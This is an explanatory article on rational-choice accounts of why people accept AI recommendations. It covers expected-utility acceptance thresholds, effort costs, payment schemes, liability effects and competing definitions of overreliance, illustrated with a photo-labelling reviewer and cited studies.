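# Rational-choice accounts of reliance on AI advice

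## The decision to accept, check or redo an AI's recommendation

Rational-choice accounts of reliance on AI advice treat following an AI's recommendation as a choice with benefits and drawbacks. Their central claim is that people who earn the same for a correct answer however they reach it, and who find the work slow or tiring, can be better off taking the AI's answer even when their own would more often be right. Computer scientists put this argument into its present mathematical form only around 2020, using older ideas from economics, the psychology of decision making, and research on automation in cockpits and control rooms.

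For example, suppose a reviewer at an online marketplace has to sort a queue of product photographs into categories, and an AI has already suggested a category for each one. She earns 10 cents for each correct label and nothing for a wrong one, whether she worked the label out herself or accepted the AI's suggestion. Here, "identical rewards" refers to this payment rule.

For each photograph, she can accept, solve or verify. Accepting means clicking on the AI's label and moving on. Solving means ignoring the suggestion, studying the photograph and choosing a category herself. Verifying means looking for signs that the suggestion is wrong and correcting it if necessary. How much time verifying saves compared with solving depends on the task. Checking a reference that an AI has supplied may take a minute when finding it would have taken an afternoon, but checking whether a blurred object is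 a kettle or a jug takes about as long as deciding from scratch. The simplest models leave verifying out. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) allow only accepting and solving, and call the choice between them a "meta-decision" because it determines how the person will reach the actual decision.

Suppose the reviewer gets 90 photographs in 100 right when she solves them herself, the AI gets 85 right, and she knows both figures. The standard way to compare her options is by expected utility, where "utility" is the value of an outcome to her on a single scale. To calculate it, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and subtracts the value of any time, effort or money the option takes. Accepting the AI's answer is worth 8.5 cents a photograph on average. Solving earns an average of 9 cents but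 takes perhaps ten seconds longer, because she has to look properly. If she would pay one cent to avoid those ten seconds, solving is worth only 8 cents to her, so accepting is better. Over 100 photographs, solving would earn her 50 cents more for almost seventeen minutes of extra looking.

The one cent is her effort cost, meaning the time, attention or unpleasantness of solving, measured in the same units as the reward. It can vary for the same task. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists several things that raise it, including fatigue, boredom and the number of other jobs a person has to do at once. Clicking "accept" takes a little effort too, but only the difference in effort between the options matters, so the models set the effort cost of accepting at zero.

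In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) write the effort cost as λ, the reward for a correct final answer as γ, and the penalty for a wrong one as β. P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is correct, and P_H is the probability that the person will be correct if they solve the task themselves. For the reviewer, γ is 10 cents, β is zero, λ is 1 cent, P_AI is 0.85 and P_H is 0.90.

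The argument doesn't require her to care only about money. She may take some pride in a correct label, or mind that shoppers will see a wrong one, and both count toward the utility of being right. If being right were worth another 20 cents to her, her edge of five correct labels per hundred would be worth 1.5 cents a photograph, which is enough to outweigh the effort, and she would solve. The argument does assume that she would rather avoid the effort and that she places only a limited value on the result.

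Maximising expected utility also depends on calibrated probabilities, as Bansal and colleagues note, because a careful calculation with wrong figures can lead to the wrong option. Probabilities are calibrated when the stated or believed chance of being correct matches the actual frequency. For example, an AI that displays "85% confident" is calibrated if 85 in 100 labels are right among all the photographs where it displays that figure. A person's beliefs about the AI can be calibrated or miscalibrated in the same way.

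Calibrated trust doesn't necessarily help a reviewer decide which of an AI's recommendations to check. The AI might be right on 99% of clear photographs and far fewer blurred ones, and average 85% overall. A reviewer who thinks it has an 85% chance of being right on every photograph is calibrated over the whole queue, but her belief doesn't help her pick out the ones that deserve a second look. Her trust lacks "resolution", the term Lee and See (2004) use in *Trust in automation* for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what a machine can do.

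### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the act of making the AI's recommendation one's own final decision, whatever the motive or belief behind it. Trust is an attitude or belief about how reliable the AI is. Everyday speech and some research confuse the two. Lee and See, reviewing decades of work on automation, found that researchers had used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention and even a behaviour. To separate these, they borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Other factors affect the later stages, so trust, in their words, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

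The reviewer may rely on the AI despite having a low opinion of it. She has seen it label a garden hose as a snake, considers it mediocre, and would rate it poorly on a questionnaire. She also believes, correctly, that she is better at the job. She still accepts its labels because, at 10 cents per correct label, the five extra she would get right per hundred photographs aren't worth the effort of examining them. Her opinion of the AI does affect her choice, though. If she thought it was right only 75 times in 100, accepting its label would be worth 7.5 cents per photograph to her, and she would go back to labelling the photographs herself. Because labelling takes effort, the AI accuracy at which she would switch is lower than her own accuracy.

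Lee and See give examples in which the time or effort needed to use automation reduces reliance on it. An operator may trust an automated controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. But an AI suggestion is already on the screen when the reviewer arrives, so the reviewer has to make an effort to do without it, and reluctance to make that effort increases reliance.

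Later writers keep the distinction between trust and reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons besides trust that people rely on AI. They also note that reliance is hard to measure. If the reviewer works out a photograph's label herself and it matches the AI's, her final answer looks the same as if she had accepted the recommendation, so an employer who sees only the finished labels can't tell how many of them she thought about.

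### Where the idea comes from

There are at least two versions of the idea that thinking takes effort and a sensible person uses it sparingly. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to the usual picture of a decision-maker who attaches a value and a probability to every outcome and computes the best option. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. In his alternative, someone selling a house settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes the rule as ending the search as soon as an option meets one's "level of aspiration", a standard that rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce.

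The other version still has people maximise, but includes the cost of searching in the calculation. Simon credited George Stigler with an influential 1961 treatment of this kind. In Stigler's example, someone buying a second-hand car keeps looking until one more look costs as much as it is likely to gain. Simon had himself shown that the problem could take this form, but he doubted that people solve it that way, since they would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated for them.

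The reviewer who compares 8.5 cents with 8 is a maximiser of Stigler's type, as are the decision-makers in most models of reliance on AI. A satisficing reviewer would accept any label that looked good enough, and while the pay stayed the same the two might make identical choices. If it changed, their choices could differ, because the maximiser would recalculate at once while the satisficer would carry on until her sense of "good enough" had moved. Simon allowed that the two procedures might lead to the same choices in the long run, as aspirations adapt.

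Psychologists then found a way to measure the trade-off between effort and accuracy. People choosing between flats or job offers sometimes weigh every feature of every option, and sometimes just take whichever is best on the feature they care about most. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, started from the proposal that people choose a strategy by weighing the effort it takes against its chance of finding the best option. They measured effort by counting elementary mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two of them. Johnson and Payne (1985), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, had already simulated several strategies this way. Some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as a full calculation and took much less work, though no single shortcut did well in every situation. On this view, using a shortcut can be rational once the effort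 of deciding is taken into account.

An AI suggestion adds an unusual option to these strategies. Accepting the AI's label takes about as few mental steps as choosing at random, but a reviewer who accepts it is right 85 times in 100. Shortcuts that people devise for themselves usually save effort by ignoring information, and they lose accuracy when that information matters. Here the AI has already done some of the processing, so the person can skip nearly all of it and lose only a little accuracy.

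The third strand is the study of automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automated systems into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. Designers or managers commit abuse when they automate a function without regard for the people who have to work around it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned.

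Parasuraman and Riley named workload and risk, alongside trust, as influences on the use of automation, and Dzindolet and colleagues built on this in their 2001 framework. It holds that a rational decision-maker relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses, and it defines misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would have done better. It attributes misuse and disuse to cognitive bias, misplaced trust and weak motivation. Motivation depends on how an operator weighs the importance of the outcome, which rewards and penalties determine, against the effort of working hard. Dzindolet and colleagues conjectured that misuse might vanish in combat, where a mistake can kill, and that disuse of good aids would be the greater worry. The framework describes in words nearly everything in the later models, but it has no formula for when the effort outweighs the importance of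 the outcome. It also treats saving effort as a source of poor team performance, whereas the later argument treats it as something a well-informed person may choose.

### A puzzle about wrong advice

People often accept wrong AI advice, and *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that they do so even when accuracy is rewarded. Most explanations point to a fault in the person's beliefs or thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues find that definitions across several disciplines consistently describe overreliance as typically unintentional and attribute it to misaligned trust or expectations. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish an "overtrust" account from a "cognitive heuristic" account, in which people use the machine's output as a mental shortcut. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation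 usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three possible errors. An operator may fail to recognise that there is a choice between machine and manual control, may misjudge the value of each, or may knowingly pick the option with the lower expected outcome.

The reviewer accepts fifteen wrong labels in every hundred, and she is hard to place in that scheme. She knows she could label the photographs correctly herself, and she has judged both options correctly. Whether she knowingly picks the worse one depends on what the "outcome" includes. She does so for all hundred photographs if only correct labels count, but she picks the better option each time if her time and attention count too. Much of the disagreement about whether people like her "overrely" is about which standard to use.

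Holstein and colleagues make the argument in general form. They use a model from Bansal and colleagues, who had assumed a rational user to work out how best to train an AI for teamwork. Holstein and colleagues instead use it to explain why people accept AI recommendations too often. They conclude that overreliance, measured by lost accuracy, can arise "even under perfect information". *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) had earlier given a similar explanation, in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with a task against those of leaving it to the AI.

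The explanations call for different remedies. If the trouble is misplaced trust, then training, confidence displays and clearer explanations of the AI's reasoning should help. These would not change the reviewer's behaviour if they only told her the AI's average accuracy, which she already knows. They could help her by showing which photographs the AI is likely to have got wrong, or by making errors quicker to spot, which would reduce the effort of checking rather than change her trust. Holstein and colleagues say the solution lies in incentives, not in training people or improving explanations. That is too strong as a general rule, because their model shows that a fully informed person can accept too much advice, but not how many of the people who accept wrong advice are fully informed.

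Many cases probably involve both a mistaken belief about the AI and a wish to avoid effort. A reviewer could overestimate the AI and also be glad of the rest, and her clicks would look the same whichever mattered more. Telling her the AI's true accuracy would help to separate the two. If she was accepting its labels because she overestimated it, she should start to label more photographs herself, but if she already had the figure right, she should carry on as before. Raising her pay for correct labels is a less clear test, because someone who accepts out of careless habit may also start to take more care.

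## Why equal pay and costly effort favour accepting advice

The marketplace reviewer accepted labels from an AI she knew to be less accurate than herself, but she would have done the work herself if the AI had been much worse. Simple algebra gives the exact AI accuracy at which a person like her would switch, based on her own accuracy, the effort the task takes, and how much she gains or loses on each answer.

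Bansal and colleagues set out the payoffs with the reward for a correct answer fixed at 1. Holstein and colleagues replaced the 1 with γ, which gives this table:

| Choice | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | γ | −β |
| Solve | γ − λ | −β − λ |

In both rows, a correct answer earns γ and a wrong one loses β. The rows differ only in the effort cost λ, which a person who solves the task incurs whether or not the answer is right.

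### The acceptance threshold

A person who accepts will be right with probability P_AI and wrong with probability 1 − P_AI. The expected utility of accepting is therefore

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

A person who solves will be right with probability P_H and pays λ in either case, so the expected utility of solving is

P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

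P_AI × (γ + β) − β ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

The β on each side cancels. Dividing by γ + β, which is positive for anyone who would rather be right than wrong, leaves

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The right-hand side is the lowest AI accuracy at which accepting is worthwhile. Without its last term, the rule would be to accept whenever the AI is at least as accurate as oneself. The last term lowers this threshold by the effort cost divided by the stake.

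Suppose a person is right 90% of the time and the AI 84% of the time. A correct answer earns one unit, a wrong answer loses one, and solving costs 0.2 units of effort. Accepting is worth 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, and solving is worth 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.60. The threshold is 0.90 − 0.2/2 = 0.80, which the AI clears. This person knows both accuracies and still gives up six correct answers in every hundred. (Whether that is a mistake depends on what one counts as a loss.)

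Now raise the reward and the penalty to 10 each. Accepting is worth 6.8 and solving 7.8, the threshold rises to 0.89, and the person solves. The task, the AI and the person's beliefs are all the same as before. The change is easier to see in another form of the rule, in which the person solves when

(P_H − P_AI) × (γ + β) > λ

The left side is the value of the extra accuracy. When the stake is 2, an edge of six percentage points is worth 0.12, which is less than the 0.2 of effort. When the stake is 20, the same edge is worth 1.2, which is more. The table below keeps P_H at 0.90 and λ at 0.2 and changes only the stake.

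| Stake (γ + β) | Threshold | Choice if P_AI is 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.80 | Accept |
| 4 | 0.85 | Solve |
| 20 | 0.89 | Solve |
| 200 | 0.899 | Solve |

The switch comes at a stake of about 3.3. Above that, the threshold approaches 0.90 but never reaches it. Holstein and colleagues point out that the gap closes completely only when λ is zero, but a gap of a tenth of a percentage point would hardly ever change a decision. The argument is persuasive where stakes are modest compared with the effort.

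The stake in the formula is the decision-maker's own, which can be much smaller than the stake for everyone else. Holstein and colleagues single out medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as worrying cases, because heavy caseloads keep the burden of effort high while pay may not reflect the value of independent judgement. A missed tumour can kill a patient, but it affects the threshold only through the doctor's conscience, reputation and legal risk. Most doctors presumably care a great deal, so their stake may be far larger than their pay alone would make it. Content moderation, which involves thousands of small decisions that nobody follows up, probably fits the argument better.

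### What identical rewards contribute

Equal pay lowers the threshold for accepting advice only when solving the problem takes effort. If solving took no effort, a person paid the same either way would always choose the more accurate option, because the options would differ only in accuracy.

Identical rewards don't compensate people for effort, so they can earn something back for it only by being right more often. In the example, the added accuracy earns 0.12 for 0.20 of effort. An employer who could observe the effort and paid 0.20 for it, whether or not the answer was right, would cancel λ and return the threshold to 0.90. Employers usually can't observe effort, so Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers that people reach independently.

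Before AI, people paid per correct image label also weren't paid separately for the effort of looking at the images. But the effortless option was to guess, and with sixteen categories a guess is right about 6% of the time. At the stakes in the example, guessing is worth about −0.88, so a person would do the work. An AI suggestion raises the accuracy of the effortless option from 6% to 84%, and the unpaid effort then starts to affect whether the person does the work.

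### From training AI to explaining people

Bansal and colleagues used the threshold to train AI systems that work well with a human partner. In their version, the AI attaches a confidence to each recommendation, and the person treats it as P_AI for that case. The person's accuracy is the same for every case. Such a person accepts the confident recommendations and solves the remaining cases alone, so the AI's accuracy on those cases does not affect the result.

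Standard training rewards an AI for accuracy on every case. Bansal and colleagues instead trained models to maximise the expected utility of the person and the AI together. A model can score higher on this measure by being less accurate on doubtful cases, which the person will solve anyway, if that lets it be confident and correct on more of the others. They therefore claim that the most accurate AI is not necessarily the best teammate.

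They tested this on simulated users who were always right when they solved a problem themselves, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, which puts the threshold at 0.75. On a dataset built to illustrate the idea, retraining cut a simple model's accuracy from about 86% to 69% but raised the average payoff from 0.59 to 0.65. One such case is enough to prove the claim as they worded it.

Results on real data were weaker. On hospital records used to predict deaths, the retrained model had a higher expected utility based on its own confidence figures (0.76 against 0.69), but a lower payoff on actual outcomes (0.77 against 0.80). On credit-risk data, the retrained model's confidence was so low that the user would have solved every case alone, for a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.575 with the more accurate original model.

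Holstein and colleagues used the inequality to explain how people behave. They interpret the term λ/(γ + β) as a cause of overreliance (in the sense of lost accuracy) that comes from the payment scheme and acts alongside misplaced trust.

The model's assumptions have to be more accurate for its new use, explaining why people accept wrong advice, because it then has to describe how people really choose. For training, a rough model of users is good enough if the resulting AI is a better partner.

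### The argument as five premises

1. Pay depends only on whether the final answer is correct.
2. Solving costs the person more than accepting.
3. The person chooses the option with the higher expected utility.
4. The person knows P_AI and P_H.
5. Accepting and solving are the only options.

If all five premises hold, a person will accept advice that is less accurate than their own judgement whenever P_AI lies between the threshold and P_H, which in the example means between 0.80 and 0.90. This conclusion follows algebraically from the premises, so an objection has to deny one of them.

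### Flat pay, bonus rules and lawsuits

Pay often doesn't depend on correctness, even in experiments on reliance. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI help. Of the 88 papers that described the components of their pay, 41 mentioned only a base payment. Under flat pay, the monetary parts of γ and β are zero. A participant with no other reason to care about the answer would accept any advice, even from an AI that was always wrong.

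Flat pay therefore strengthens the case for accepting advice, but it also makes the evidence from such studies harder to use. Participants may accept bad advice only because nobody gave them a reason not to. Those who solve the task themselves must have a motive the experimenter didn't supply, such as interest in the task or wanting to do a decent job.

The stake can also be very small when studies pay bonuses. One study in the review paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one, so the stake was 7 cents. If solving the problem oneself is six percentage points more accurate than accepting the advice, it earns an average of 0.42 cents more. Someone who values their time at $12 an hour, a rate that another of the studies paid, should then solve the problem only if it takes at most about 1.3 seconds longer than accepting.

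A third study paid $5 to anyone whose overall accuracy passed 65%. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a participant who accepted all of its advice would almost always earn the bonus, provided there were enough questions to make an unlucky result unlikely. Any further accuracy would earn them almost nothing more, however easy the task.

A person's payoff can also depend on how they reached the answer. The best evidence comes from medicine, where people seem to judge a doctor's error differently depending on what the AI had recommended. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to imagine a lawsuit over a chemotherapy dose that had harmed a patient. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision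 was.

Among the US adults, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the doctor had overruled the AI. For a nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. The treatment and the harm were the same within each pair, so the AI's recommendation accounts for the difference. The effect was less consistent in Germany, where the recommendation made a significant difference for only one of the two doses in each group.

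Research on radiologists supports the same conclusion. Penn State describes research in which mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if they had disagreed. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), people see a radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it.

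All of these are judgements about imaginary cases, and real courts may differ. If the pattern holds, though, an error against the AI's advice costs a doctor more than the same error in line with it. Call the extra penalty δ, and let q be the probability that a person who solves will overrule a correct AI and be wrong. The threshold becomes

P_H − (λ + qδ)/(γ + β)

With q at 0.08 and δ at 1, the threshold in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.76. It also stays below P_H when λ is zero, so even a doctor who found the work effortless would have a reason to defer to a less accurate AI. When rewards are identical, effort is the only source of the gap between the threshold and P_H, but rewards in a hospital may differ. An employer who punished staff for approving wrong AI answers without checking them would raise the threshold.

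### The effort of accepting and the value of solving

Accepting advice can take effort too. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that the effort AI removes from producing material comes back as other work, including planning what to ask for and checking the result. Any such work reduces λ, the difference in effort between solving and accepting. If accepting took 0.15 units of effort in the example and solving took 0.20, λ would be 0.05 and the threshold 0.875. The 84% AI would fall below that threshold, so the person would reject its advice and solve the problem themselves.

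This objection is strongest for open-ended work, where the user has to explain the task to a chatbot before getting any advice. It hardly applies to the marketplace reviewer, who is given ready-made labels.

People can also value solving a task for its own sake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) observes that delegation may take away some of the value of an activity even when the AI completes it successfully, and cites evidence that people feel less ownership of text an AI wrote for them. In the formula, enjoyment or pride in the work reduces λ. If it outweighs the effort, λ is negative and the threshold rises above P_H, so the person will do some work that the AI would do better. At λ = −0.2, the threshold in the example is 1.00, so the person would hand the task over only to an AI that never made a mistake.

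### Maximising expected utility

Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that biases and attitudes to risk may lead people to depart from expected utility. Some of these departures barely weaken the argument. Kaur and colleagues, for example, cite prospect theory, on which people are more sensitive to losses than to gains. If the person in the example felt losses twice as strongly as gains, the stake would in effect be 3 rather than 2, the threshold would be 0.83, and accepting would still be the better choice. If they felt losses three times as strongly, the threshold would be 0.85 and they would solve the task themselves. Loss aversion works like a larger penalty, so it narrows the gap between the threshold and P_H but doesn't close it.

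Random lapses matter even less. Bansal and colleagues suggest modelling them with a person who accepts only some of the time when the rule is to accept. In the example, a person who accepted 80% of the time in such cases would average 85.2% accuracy instead of 84%.

A consistent reluctance to take good advice would be a more serious problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own. The experimenters told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Under the rule, a gap that wide means everyone should accept the AI's answers, regardless of the effort involved. But when participants saw those answers, their accuracy rose to only 49.8%. If the AI did about as well on these questions as it had before, participants rejected a lot of correct advice that would also have saved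 them work. The shortfall would be weaker evidence of reluctance if the AI did worse on these questions, or if participants didn't believe the 76% figure.

### Mistaken beliefs about accuracy

People act on what they believe the accuracies are, and those beliefs can be far off. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compared participants' estimates of an AI's accuracy with how often it had been right. The estimates were off by an average of about 14 percentage points in one condition and 18 in the other. Effort shifts the threshold in the example by only 10 points, so errors of this size could easily determine whether someone accepts the advice.

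Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time but the person believes it is right 84% of the time. The person accepts its advice expecting a payoff of 0.68 but gets 0.40 on average, less than the 0.60 from solving the problem alone. Unlike the fully informed person, this one loses both accuracy and value. Underestimating the AI has the opposite effect. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who believes an AI is right 60% of the time when the true figure is 65%, and finds that the worker does more of the work by hand. This can prevent harmful delegation, but it can also keep the worker from using an AI that would have helped.

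People also misjudge their own competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 participants, in which those who overestimated theirs tended to rely too little on AI advice. Overconfidence raises the threshold, so it can offset the effect of effort. If the person in the example believed they were always right, their threshold would be 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90. They would accept advice only when the AI was at least as accurate as they really are, which is the rule that gets the most answers right. Correcting only their self-image would lower the threshold to 0.80 and make their decisions less accurate.

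When people don't know the accuracies, the argument no longer predicts which way they will err. They still have an incentive to accept advice, but a mistaken belief about the accuracies can strengthen or outweigh it.

### More than two options

Most people who use AI can do more than copy its answer or ignore it. Bansal and colleagues expect users to combine the AI's recommendation with their own evidence, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* includes verification as a separate choice. Even a crude check can change which option is best. If the person in the example could catch half of the AI's errors with 0.05 units of effort, without changing any correct answers, they would be right 92% of the time. Checking would then be worth 0.79, compared with 0.68 for accepting and 0.60 for solving. It would also be more accurate than solving, so a person trying to save effort and an employer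 who cares only about accuracy would both be content with it.

Where checking takes as much effort as solving, as with the blurred photographs, the choice is back to accepting or solving.

Adding options doesn't remove the conflict between accuracy and effort either. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision-maker who sees the AI's advice and then decides how much information to gather, given the effort it takes. "Gross utility" is the value of the decision before subtracting that effort. Advice can lower gross utility because the decision-maker may respond by gathering less information, even when that is the best choice once effort is counted. Accuracy can therefore fall even when people don't face an all-or-nothing choice, although the threshold formula applies only when they do.

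### AI that is more accurate than the person

Under the rule, a person should accept the advice when P_AI is above P_H, even if λ is zero. They may be glad to save the effort, but they don't need that reason to accept, because accepting also gets more answers right.

This situation is increasingly common. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the AI significantly outperformed people on decision tasks and did about as well as they did at creating things. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex medical cases (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

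In such comparisons, P_H depends on what the people were allowed to use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 study in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of a set of difficult published cases and physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues. A doctor at work can do both, which raises P_H but also raises λ, because both take time. The formula should use the accuracy and effort of the best method the person would actually choose.

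When the AI is more accurate, people could match its performance by accepting all its answers. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. That average covers both tasks where the person was stronger and tasks where the AI was. When the AI was stronger, any shortfall must come from people changing or rejecting answers they should have kept, whereas the effort argument is meant to explain why people accept advice.

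The argument is needed only when the AI's accuracy falls between the threshold and P_H, where a fully informed person would solve the problem themselves if it took no effort. An AI that is more accurate than a person overall can still fall in this range on some cases. For example, an AI that is right 95% of the time may be right on only 85% of the cases it finds hardest. If a person would get 90% of those cases right, whether accepting the advice is the better choice again depends on how much effort solving takes.

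## When a rational acceptance counts as overreliance

Researchers use "overreliance" in at least four ways, so accepting an AI's advice can be the best choice available and still count as overreliance. This can happen when a person who gets 90% of answers right accepts advice from an AI that gets 84% right. The table applies each meaning to the earlier example, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and solving takes 0.2 units of effort.

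| Standard | Accepting is overreliance when | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | the advice turns out to be wrong | Overreliance in 16 cases out of 100 |
| Accuracy lost | the person's own answer was more likely to be right | Overreliance in all 100 cases, losing six correct answers |
| Value lost to the decision-maker | solving would have been worth more to the person, after effort | No overreliance |
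| Value lost to others | solving would have been worth more to the institution or the people affected | Depends on their stakes |

### Wrong advice and lost accuracy

The easiest standard to measure counts accepting wrong advice as overreliance. An experimenter needs to know only what the AI recommended, what the person chose and what the right answer was. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used this plain version. Another ten also considered the answer each participant gave before seeing the advice. Suppose, for example, that a participant starts with a wrong answer, sees a wrong recommendation and ends with a wrong answer. The plain version counts this as overreliance, but the second version leaves it out because the participant and the AI were both wrong to begin with.

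Other common measures don't account for correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues list the "switch fraction" (how often people change their first answer to match the AI's) and the "weight of advice" (how far they move toward the AI's answer on a continuous scale). A high figure on either could be good or bad, depending on the advice.

Judging reliance by outcomes is a problem because the person can't see them in advance. In the example, nothing distinguishes the 16 wrong recommendations from the 84 correct ones. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call reliance judged this way "outcome-graded" and object to it using two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, so the same decision counts as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other. They also ask whether seeing the best doctor in the world was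 a mistake if the treatment failed.

Outcome grading can also obscure large differences in performance. Fok and Weld imagine two people who get 80% and 50% right on their own. Each has an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations make it obvious when it is right. Both people accept all the correct recommendations and solve the remaining problems themselves. By outcomes their reliance is almost perfect, yet one ends up 82% accurate and the other 55%. The worse policy can even score better, because someone who always accepts an AI that is right 99.999% of the time accepts all of its wrong recommendations, while someone who ignores it accepts none.

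Still, a count of accepted errors is useful to anyone who has to deal with them. Sixteen wrong labels in every hundred reach the marketplace's shoppers, even if it was sensible to accept them. The marketplace would need to compare that with the ten that would get through if the reviewer did all the work herself.

Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, in which a person should accept when the AI is expected to do better than they would. This is the accuracy standard, under which the person in the example should solve every time. Whether an acceptance counts as overreliance depends on what information goes into the expectation. A photographer may do well to trust a camera's automatic exposure in general, but experienced photographers override it for snowy landscapes, where it tends to go wrong. Leaving the camera on automatic in the snow is overreliance if the expectation takes the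 scene into account, but not if it is based only on the camera's overall record.

Noticing the snow takes no effort, but spotting the photographs that an AI is likely to mislabel may take nearly as much effort as labelling them. The accuracy standard does not count this effort. Fok and Weld accept that speed or mental load can matter more than accuracy in some settings, but their definition of appropriate reliance includes neither.

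### Whose stakes count

Once effort counts, accepting the AI's advice is worth 0.68 to the person and solving the case themselves is worth 0.60. If we judge mistakes by the value the decision-maker loses, solving would be the mistake, because it loses them 0.08 per case. By this standard, people can overrely only if they have the probabilities wrong or fail to act on them, so a well-informed person who maximises expected utility never does.

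Other people's interests may differ from the worker's. Suppose first that the institution also gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1 from a wrong one, and that the worker's effort counts as a loss. The totals then match the worker's, so accepting is efficient, even though it is less accurate.

Suppose the institution gains and loses 5 instead of 1, while the worker's stakes stay the same. Accepting is worth 5 × (0.84 − 0.16) = 3.4 to the institution, and solving is worth 5 × (0.90 − 0.10) − 0.2 = 3.8. Solving adds 0.6 of value for 0.2 of effort. The worker still prefers to accept, which leaves them 0.08 better off per case but causes the institution a net loss of 0.4.

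The institution's acceptance threshold uses the same formula as the worker's, but with the institution's stake. At a stake of 10, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.2/10 = 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the worker. The two therefore disagree only when the AI's accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.88. If the AI were 89% accurate, both would want the worker to accept its advice, even though the worker's own judgment would be right slightly more often.

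The worker and the institution conflict only if their stakes differ, and a small difference may not be enough. An institution with a stake of 3, for example, would still want the worker to accept the 84% AI's advice. The worker's stake can also be the larger one. A reviewer who hates to get a label wrong may spend more time studying photographs of kettles than the labels are worth to anyone else.

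These calculations count the worker's effort as a loss to the institution, but the institution may not bear it. An employer who pays by the label loses nothing if the reviewer spends ten more seconds on each one. Setting effort to zero makes the employer's threshold 0.90, the same as under the accuracy standard. The model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* has a separate weight for how much of the worker's effort the institution bears. Accuracy is therefore the right standard for someone who suffers from the errors and bears none of the effort. A patient waiting for a scan result is close to that position, but a hospital usually isn't, because time a radiologist spends on one scan is taken from another.

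### Team optimum or misalignment

Bansal and colleagues derive the same threshold as Holstein and colleagues but judge it in the opposite way. Bansal and colleagues count effort as part of the utility of the person and the AI as a team, so they consider the lower threshold the team's best policy. Someone who insisted on 90% accuracy would make the team worse off. Holstein and colleagues call this lowering of the threshold a "structural misalignment". They judge the result by accuracy, so lowering the threshold to save any effort at all counts as a fault.

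The algebra doesn't show which view is right. Bansal and colleagues are right if the reward, the penalty and the effort cover everything that matters to everyone, but they warn that this may not hold in practice. In their ethical statement, they write that underestimating the harm from mistakes can lead to serious errors even when people follow the policy, and that complete trust in a confident AI may shift responsibility where it doesn't belong. They describe the policy as potentially dangerous in real settings.

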